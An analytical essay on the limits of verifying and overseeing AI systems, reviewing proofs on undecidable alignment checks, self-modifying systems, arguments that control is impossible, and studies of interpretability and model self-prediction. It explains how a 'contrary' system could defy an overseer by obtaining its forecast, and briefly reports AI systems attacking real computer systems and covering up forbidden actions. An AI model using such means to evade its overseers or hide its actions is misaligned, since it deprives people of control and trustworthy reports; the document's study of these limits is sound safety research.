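Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the impossibility result but draw a constructive conclusion from it. They assume a program J, the judge, which takes an input and a system's output and approves or rejects the output. A system is aligned if J approves its output on every input.

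The paper first gives an informal diagonal argument, in which an adversary runs a proposed alignment verifier on its own code and then behaves in a way that makes the verdict false. The formal proof is a reduction from the halting problem.

The impossibility concerns arbitrary systems, so Melo and colleagues suggest building systems from a few components that provably have the desired property, and combining them only in ways that preserve it. This gives infinitely many systems that need no further check. For example, a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat might return a number below 0 or above 1. A final step that changes anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1 guarantees a valid probability, whatever the rest of the network does.

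They also want every system to halt. An ordinary neural network always halts because it performs a fixed number of calculations. If its input has L bits, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, so one can in principle run the network on each input and apply J to each output.

Melo and colleagues say that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable too, but this also requires a finite number of inputs. For any program T, there is another program that, on input n, runs T for n steps and returns 1 if T has stopped and 0 if it hasn't. The second program always halts, but deciding whether it returns 0 on every input means deciding whether T runs forever.

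Even when a program has finitely many possible inputs, checking them all can take too long. Melo and colleagues mention 2⁸⁰ as a manageable number of steps, which a computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would finish in two weeks. At 8 bits per character, there are 2⁸⁰⁰ possible 100-character questions, or more than 10²⁴⁰.

A filter avoids this search. The system runs J on each output and replaces any rejected output with a default that J accepts. Every final output then passes J, and nobody has to check the inputs in advance. The filter adds running time and sometimes returns a useless default answer.

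The filter is only as reliable as J, and Melo and colleagues regard writing J as the main difficulty. If the output is a program, and J has to determine what it will do when run, the problem of predicting harm comes up again. J could reject every program whose effects it can't establish, but that would make the system less useful.

A language model stops after a maximum number of words, but an agent that calls the model in a loop may never stop, and J may have judged only single responses. Melo and colleagues propose a limit on the whole process, such as a counter that forces the agent into a final state. They note that halting does not make a system aligned, but only makes it possible to find out whether it is.

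The diagonal argument doesn't refute this proposal, because an adversary that runs the verifier may exceed the time limit. But the verifier must be larger or slower than the systems it checks. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that checking one computer would take a much bigger one, and that it would take a still bigger one to check that.

### Safe, trusted and general

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, consider a checker, A, that may answer "don't know". They define three terms:

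- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim.
- Trust is the assumption that the system is safe.
- A system is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it has some chance of solving every problem to which a human has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI. In the simplest case, the system A always halts and uses no randomness. Let G be a program that runs A on G's own code. If A answers that G always halts, G goes into an endless loop. Otherwise G returns 0. A safe A can't answer that G always halts, because the answer would be false. So G returns 0 and halts. Anyone who assumes that A is safe can follow this proof that G always halts, but A can never give that answer.

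If A may run forever or toss coins, G can't simply wait for A's answer, so this version of G takes a program P and a record T of a run of A. G checks that T is a possible record of A examining P, which always finishes because T is finite. If it is, and T ends with the verdict that P always halts, G runs P on the pair (P, T) and returns "Not" followed by P's output. Otherwise, G returns 0.

If A is safe, P halts whenever T contains this verdict, so G always halts. Suppose A could reach this verdict about G, and let T be the record of that run. Given the pair (G, T), G would return "Not" followed by its own output on (G, T), but no finite text can equal itself with "Not" added in front. So A has no chance of giving the right answer about G. This is a complete diagonal proof, in which adding "Not" is the function with no fixed point.

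Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version with a time limit. For any number of steps N, there is a program for which a short proof shows that, if A is safe, the program doesn't halt within N steps. But a safe A has to answer "don't know" about this program unless A runs for almost N steps. The same is true of some route-finding problems, since one can treat each state of a running program as a point on a map and each step as a road. A can take about a trillion steps to rule out a route on such a map with a trillion points, although a person has a short proof that there is none.

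The conflict remains even if A is allowed a margin of error. Suppose that whenever A answers "halts" with a probability p above zero, the program's true chance of halting must be within 0.25 of p, and likewise for "does not halt". If A meets this standard and always finishes, some program provably halts with a probability of at least 0.99, yet A always answers "don't know" about it. That program runs A repeatedly to estimate how likely a particular answer is. This kind of construction does not work against reflective oracles because no program can calculate their probabilities, whereas anyone with a copy of A can sample its answers.

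These proofs are correct, but much of their conclusion depends on the definitions. The human's advantage over A comes entirely from trust, which is the assumption that A is safe. A system like A could also prove "if A is safe, then G always halts". The human uses the assumption to conclude that G always halts. If A did the same and gave that answer, G would loop forever and A would no longer be safe.

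A careful person would fail the same test if a program could imitate them exactly. One could then build a version of G that this person could never truthfully say halts, although a colleague who trusts them could. Panigrahy and Sharan claim only that for each safe and trusted system, there are some problems that people can solve and the system can't, not that human reasoning is superior in general.

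Their standard for AGI also allows no exceptions, so a system that fails on G doesn't qualify, even if it surpasses people at everything else. They acknowledge that such a system could solve a vast number of interesting problems. Training a new version of A to handle G doesn't meet the standard, because the new version has its own G. They speculate that problems which refer to the system solving them may come up in practice once AI systems are general enough.

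In a later version of the paper, Panigrahy and Sharan replaced "safety" with "accuracy" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning". "Accuracy" is the better word because a system that gave correct instructions for making a weapon would count as safe under the original definition.

### Certifying a system that changes itself

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that designing systems to halt does not solve the problem. He accepts that one can check any single finite system exhaustively. But a system that modifies itself might turn into any other finite system, so he thinks a guarantee has to cover them all.

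No program can provide such a guarantee in general. This follows from Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 proof that no program can list all the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. The proof is another reduction, which translates each Turing machine into a sentence describing a completed run of the machine. Such a run fits on a finite grid of times and tape squares, so the sentence is true in some finite structure exactly when the machine halts.

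However, the theorem concerns structures of every finite size. A system with a fixed amount of memory can have only finitely many configurations, no matter how it modifies itself, so an exhaustive check is possible in principle. The check may take far too long, as Gumbau Mezquita illustrates with chess, which is finite but has about 10⁴⁴ positions.

His main new result concerns self-modification. Let x be the code of the present system and Φ(x) the code of its next version, where Φ is a total program. Safety is a property of behaviour, and a program that never halts on any input counts as unsafe. There are three further conditions:

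- The behaviour of the next version depends only on the behaviour of the present one.
- The next version of a program that never halts is also unsafe.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe next version.

He proves that no program can then decide, for every x, whether x and Φ(x) are alike (both safe or both unsafe). As he points out, this is Rice's theorem applied to a new property, so the proof again relies on the undecidability of the halting problem.

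Gumbau Mezquita then infers that even if we know x is safe, no program can decide whether Φ(x) will be. This doesn't follow, and his own example contradicts it. There, a program is safe if it halts on every input, and Φ produces a version that halts on no input except possibly 0. Every next version is therefore unsafe, even when x is safe, and the only hard part is finding out whether x is safe now.

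The claim is true for some other choices of Φ. Suppose that on input y, the next version Φ(x) runs x on input 0, treats the answer as the code of a program, and runs that program for y steps. If the program halts within those steps, Φ(x) loops forever. Otherwise, it returns what x returns on y. Let x be a program that always returns the number n. We know that x is safe, but Φ(x) is safe only if program n never halts, and no method can decide for every n whether program n halts.

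Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety, but there is a simple counterexample. As before, a program is safe if it halts on every input. Suppose each new version, given an input y, first runs the previous version on 0. If the result is 7, the new version loops forever. If it is any other number, the new version runs the previous version on y and adds 1 to the answer. This meets all his conditions. If the first version always returns 8, the next always returns 9, the one after that 10, and so on. The behaviour never stops changing, but every version halts. This can be proved in one line, even though the question is undecidable over all starting points.

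Gumbau Mezquita argues that having a second AI supervise the first, a third supervise the second, and so on never produces a final guarantee, because each supervisor is as hard to certify as the system below it. His theorem assumes that the supervisors also modify themselves. He explains why a supervisor would need to be able to run any program, but a universal Turing machine can do that without changing its own instructions. Engineers could likewise keep a supervisor fixed and try to prove that one program correct.

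*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives another reason, unrelated to halting, why a chain of supervisors may fail. It describes each agent by which inputs it can tell apart. With finitely many inputs, a chain of ever sharper supervisors ends after finitely many steps, but no agent can certify that the one above it is good enough. An agent can discover that its supervisor is sharper if the supervisor responds differently to two inputs that look the same to the agent, but it can't tell whether those responses are right.

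Gumbau Mezquita's last theorem concerns checkers that observe a system's behaviour on a limited set of inputs at each stage. For any such checker that approves when everything it observes is correct, he describes a system that behaves well on those inputs and badly on all others. He calls this a diagonal argument in the tradition of Cantor and Turing, but the system doesn't run the checker or reverse its verdict.

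This weakness of testing does not apply to every checker that finishes in a finite time, because a checker can also read the code. No finite number of tests can show that a program returns an even number on every input, but if its code doubles the input, a short proof can show this.

### The case that control is unsolvable

Some researchers draw a much broader conclusion from such results. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) gathers arguments from several fields that people cannot fully control advanced AI. Haider argues that Gödel's theorem, the halting problem and other limits together prove that containing AI is impossible. Haider defines complete control as being able to fully predict an AI's actions and having it meet every safety requirement. Few people control anything to that degree, so ruling out complete control leaves open whether weaker control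 would be enough.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes the more limited claim that nobody can reliably certify a system for open-ended use. It accepts that narrow alignment problems may be solvable and that the general impossibility results concern the worst case. As practical evidence, it cites Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, who found in 2026 that software for detecting hidden malicious instructions did little better than chance against attacks that manipulate the context. They argue that fixed rules either let such attacks through or block legitimate requests. The theorem about harm leaves open the option of blocking too much rather than too little, but this can prevent legitimate use.

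The best case for the view that control is unsolvable rests on the limits of feedback loops, not on undecidability. In such a loop, a controller senses its surroundings, predicts the effects of its actions, compares them with a goal and corrects the difference. Sensors miss most effects, predictions leave things out, and corrections arrive late. If AI systems ran all the mines, factories and power stations needed to make their own parts, their effects on the world would far exceed what any monitor could track, and extra monitors would have effects of their own.

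The argument is that selection would push the undetected effects in one direction, whereas random effects might cancel out. Components whose side effects happen to help people or machines maintain and copy them would become more common, whatever anyone intended. Error correction would remove the harmful variants it could detect and leave the rest to spread. The conditions that suit machines also differ from those that suit people. For example, making computer chips requires temperatures above 1,400 °C, and chips run well in cold that would kill a person. Over decades or centuries, the environment would drift towards conditions that suit machines and that people can't survive.

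One objection is that a capable AI with good goals would foresee this drift and prevent it, if necessary by shutting down itself and all other AIs. Before doing anything else, it could also design successors with strong error correction. Defenders of the argument reply that a system can correct only the kinds of error it knows how to detect. For example, a check for corrupted bits won't find a computer virus, and a virus scan won't find a neural network trained to misbehave when it receives a secret signal. They add that even an AI with good goals must keep comparing its predictions with a world too complex for it to model fully.

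This argument has an advantage over the proofs based on halting, because it concerns whether people can achieve as much control as they need, rather than whether control can be perfect. But it does not measure how much control they need or how much they can achieve. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C by measuring and correcting the temperature, without tracking every molecule of air. Defenders of the argument accept that machines can regulate temperature and pressure, but believe that human survival depends on too many other conditions. How many of those conditions people or AI systems could monitor and correct, and how quickly selection would work against them, are empirical questions.

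## What an overseer can know without a complete model

The diagonal argument limits what an overseer can forecast only if the overseer's aim is very ambitious. Let O(a, s) be the overseer's forecast of whether system a will take a certain action, such as deleting a file, in situation s. The forecast is 1 if the overseer expects the action and 0 if it expects the system not to take it. These forecasts fill a table with a row for each system and a column for each situation.

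The argument shows that the following four statements can't all be true:

- O covers every system in a certain class, in every situation.
- O always answers 0 or 1.
- O is never wrong.
- Some system in the class obtains O's forecast about itself before acting, and does the opposite.

O has to make a forecast about this contrary system, and either answer will be wrong. The overseer doesn't have to be a program, and could be a committee of experts. No system can run a copy of the committee, but the argument still applies if someone tells the system what the committee expects.

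A system with access to the forecast may have no reason to defy it. A commenter on *Diagonalization* mentions a puzzle in which an agent gains by staying predictable. A predictor puts a large prize in a box only if it expects the agent to take that box and leave a smaller prize behind. The agent has more computing power and could try to outguess the predictor. But the predictor leaves the box empty if it can't follow the agent's reasoning, so the agent does best by thinking simply enough to be understood.

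### Less ambitious aims

An overseer that studies one fixed system has to fill in only one row of the table. Suppose a lift serves ten floors and has one call button on each. It can be at any of 10 floors, with any of 1,024 combinations of buttons pressed, so an engineer can check all 10,240 situations on a computer. The diagonal argument doesn't rule this out, because the lift's behavior doesn't depend on the engineer's results. But the check covers only this version of the lift's program, so the engineer has to repeat it after any change. A single row can also be as hard to fill in as a whole table if the system runs any program it receives, as HaltHarm does.

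An overseer can test its forecasts on a random sample of situations instead of all of them. If its forecasts are right in 1,000 situations chosen at random, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below 0.3 per cent. This applies only to situations chosen in the same way. Even at an error rate of 0.3 per cent, a system that acts ten million times a day would contradict the overseer's forecasts 30,000 times a day. An average can also hide a complete failure, since an overseer that is always right about 999 systems and always wrong about one contrary system has an average error rate of only 0.1 per cent.

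An overseer with enough extra computing time can run any system in a time-limited class to the end, as the larger simulators did. Besides needing that extra computing time, the overseer may get its forecast too late. If it simulates a system at a tenth of the system's speed and both start together, the forecast for a one-hour task arrives nine hours after the task has ended. To get the forecast in time, the overseer must use a faster computer or make the system wait.

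Hiding the forecast from the system takes no extra computation, but it restricts what the overseer can do. If the system has enough time to run the overseer's code, the overseer has to keep that code secret too. The overseer also can't use the forecast in any way that reveals it to the system. For example, if the overseer displays a warning only when it expects the system to delete a file, the warning reveals the forecast to any system that can see it.

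### An overseer that may abstain

The overseer can also answer "don't know". In this example, each system receives a whole number as its situation and prints 0 or 1. The overseer runs a copy of the system for up to 1,000 steps. If the copy prints a digit in that time, the overseer reports the digit, and otherwise it answers "don't know". Here is how it does with four systems:

| System | What it does | Overseer's answer |
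|---|---|---|
| Constant | Prints 0 at once | 0 |
| Parity | Prints 1 if the number's last digit is odd, and 0 if it is even | Correct digit, unless the number is too long to read in time |
| Slow | Counts to 5,000, then prints 1 | Don't know |
| Contrary | Runs the overseer on itself, prints 1 if the answer is 0, and prints 0 otherwise | Don't know |

This overseer is never wrong, because it reports only what it has observed a system do. It abstains on Contrary because Contrary must finish running its copy of the overseer before it can print anything. That takes more than 1,000 steps, after which Contrary prints 0.

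An improved overseer could avoid abstaining on Slow by determining from the loop in Slow's program that it will end with a 1. It could also answer 0 for Contrary, since Contrary contains a copy of the old overseer and will go on printing 0. But someone can then build a new Contrary from the improved overseer, as with the amended F, and the improved overseer must answer "don't know" about it to avoid an error.

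An overseer that always says "don't know" is never wrong, so an overseer's usefulness depends on how often it can give a definite answer about systems that people want to use. Suppose a company runs only the systems that its overseer can predict. The company loses little by rejecting Contrary, but rejecting Slow might deprive it of something useful. The diagonal argument implies that the overseer must abstain on the contrary systems, but it doesn't require abstaining on any system like Slow.

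The overseer can still answer other questions about Contrary. Contrary has no instruction for sending messages, so an overseer that reads its program can correctly predict that it will never send one. Contrary can make a forecast false only if the forecast is about something it can change in response, and it can change only the digit. Engineers can limit what a system is able to do so that some forecasts about it hold however it responds to them.

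### Networks with fixed weights

A neural network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose a network's developers stop changing its weights when they release it, and it accepts inputs only up to a certain length. A language model of this kind reads text as tokens (words or parts of words), carries out a limited number of calculations, and gives a probability for each possible next token. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can do the same calculations, so a total program can fill in the network's whole row of the table.

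The program that chooses tokens may do so at random, but this doesn't make the row uncomputable. If the network gives the three tokens of a reply probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 in turn, the probability of the whole reply is their product, 0.18. An overseer could in principle add up the probabilities of all the replies it considers harmful.

As with the 100-character questions, there are far too many possible inputs to check one by one, but for some networks a check can cover many inputs at once. Melo and colleagues point to a method for networks that behave linearly around each input. Suppose each unit of a network returns 0 when its total input is negative and otherwise returns that total. For all inputs where the same units return 0, the network's output is a linear function of its input, so a check can cover them together using ordinary algebra. But each unit can either return 0 or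 not, so 10 units have up to 1,024 patterns and 300 units have up to about 10⁹⁰. Language models also contain steps that are not linear even within one pattern, so this method does not directly apply to them.

The obstacles with such a network are the computation needed to check it and the number of possible inputs. These obstacles don't follow from the diagonal argument. More computing power or a better method of checking would reduce them, but neither could produce an overseer for which all four statements about O are true.

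An AI agent can also run other programs, possibly including a copy of its overseer. The overseer then has to predict the network and its computer as one system. If they have a time limit and fixed memory, an overseer with more time can still compute their behavior, provided it knows what the agent will receive from outside.

For a single known input, the overseer can run a copy of the network. But the overseer may not know which situations the system will meet. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) explains that behavioural tests cover only a small fraction of the situations a system may encounter. Tests of long tasks that involve tools or several parties are especially expensive to build, and behaviour in them is hard to measure accurately.

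### Explaining a network

Running a copy of a network shows what it does, but not why. The weights are a complete model in the sense that anyone who has them can calculate every output. Anthropic's interpretability team hoped for a different kind of complete model, one that divides a network into parts people can understand and describes how those parts together produce its behaviour. The theorem about interpreters does not rule out such a description of a particular network.

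Lindsey gives practical reasons why the team no longer puts this aim first. AI systems have already misbehaved, for example by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. Models can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more of their thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better at unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models.

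Lindsey says that a complete account of a network's mechanisms has also proved difficult, and that translating internal activity into text has proved more practical. Anthropic already uses such translations for monitoring, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team had reported a similar shift from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving particular safety problems. None of these difficulties follows from the diagonal argument either.

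Some researchers are more optimistic about detailed explanations. Researchers had found many neurons, the individual units of a network, that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are easier to understand than this suggests. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", and during training it came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself" as well. The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", so someone who hadn't seen the neuron develop might think it had two unrelated jobs.

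Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, have one main job, and that researchers do not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. In 2023, an earlier project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of a model's neurons interpretable. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the exact figures depend on what counts as one job. In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also find that short descriptions can capture what neurons do and help predict when they will be active. However, understanding most neurons individually is not the same as predicting what the whole network will do.

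One way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps someone predict behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, did this by editing prompts and measuring how the responses changed. In 26 of 30 responses, Google's model Gemma 3 27B misread a short function, stating that randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", had apparently misled it, because it made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses when the researchers changed them to "a" and "b".

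The researchers gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change a certain behaviour. In some trials, Claude could also use one of three tools that describe a network's internal activity in words. None of the tools improved its predictions, and results were similar with models from OpenAI and Google.

The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and what the edit would change, but rarely connected them. When an edit did change the behaviour, one tool's descriptions explicitly identified the cause only 0.6 per cent of the time. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier studies, in which researchers trained a hidden behaviour into a model for other researchers or AI systems to find. The results may therefore depend on whether the behaviour is artificial or arises naturally. Karvonen and colleagues did not let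 the predictor run the edited prompt, which would have given it the answer.

### Models that predict models

A model's own explanations can be more useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. In one set, a model decided whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Other models then predicted its answer for a patient who differed in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it.

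Explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models. The researchers measured each improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible. If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, for example, the improvement is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30 per cent. The results ranged from 11 to 37 per cent.

But in about 5 to 15 per cent of cases, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one such case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to either drive straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It drove straight on, explaining that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, though an overseer who trusted the explanation would have predicted that it would drive straight on again.

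A model's explanations of its own answers also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answers. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a disagreement over similar evidence. Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict that same behaviour. Song and colleagues reply that models are good at predicting any model similar to them, and that each model is most similar to itself.

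Blandfort and Pawar looked for self-knowledge of a broader kind. Instead of single answers, their 12 models had to predict how often they would behave in certain ways. In one of the nine tests, the researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, in each of many academic subjects. They then compared the forecasts with the measured rates, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect linear match and 0 if there is no linear relationship. The averages across the tests were:

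| Basis for the forecast | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's forecast about itself, given a description of the test | 0.04 |
| The same, given its results in other parts of the test | 0.19 |
| The same, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its forecast about "capable AI agents in general", given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' forecasts about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
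| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

A model's forecasts about itself were less useful than measurements of other models. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have some information about how AI assistants behave in general but little about their own tendencies. On tests of harmful behaviour, models given only a description of the test predicted rates for themselves about 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. The largest models were not clearly better than smaller ones at predicting their own behaviour.

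Measurements of other models help less when models differ a lot. They predicted which subjects a model would find hard with a correlation of 0.83, because models mostly struggle with the same subjects. In one test of whether agents follow the policies they are given, the correlation was −0.09. Watching the same model in newly written situations of a similar kind didn't help much either, with an average correlation of 0.14. So an overseer can find out what a network does in a known situation by running a copy, but the result may not carry over to a situation that only looks similar.

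Forecasts can be much better for narrower kinds of decision. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), a statistical model accounts for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the outputs of highly capable language models in three domains, but it does much worse with less capable ones. The statistical model was tested on new cases after it had been fitted to examples of the same kind of decision. Its predictions did not require a full account of the networks' mechanisms.

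The errors in these studies do not come from systems acting contrary to forecasts of their behaviour. In Blandfort and Pawar's main tests, models predicted their own behaviour separately from the behaviour being measured, so they were not responding to a forecast. Their predictions were poor for more ordinary reasons, such as a lack of information about themselves and a bias in their own favour.

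Training can give a model some of the missing information. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own responses, and the models also improved on kinds of prompts not used in training. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour and found narrower gains. A model could learn to predict the recorded behaviour, but the training also changed that behaviour, so its predictions partly described how it had behaved before training.

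Blandfort and Pawar call this a "fixed-point problem". A pollster faces a similar problem when a forecast changes the vote. The researchers would need a record that still describes the model after the model has learned from it. Repeating the measurement and training might eventually produce such a record, because the training does not make the model do the opposite of what the record describes.
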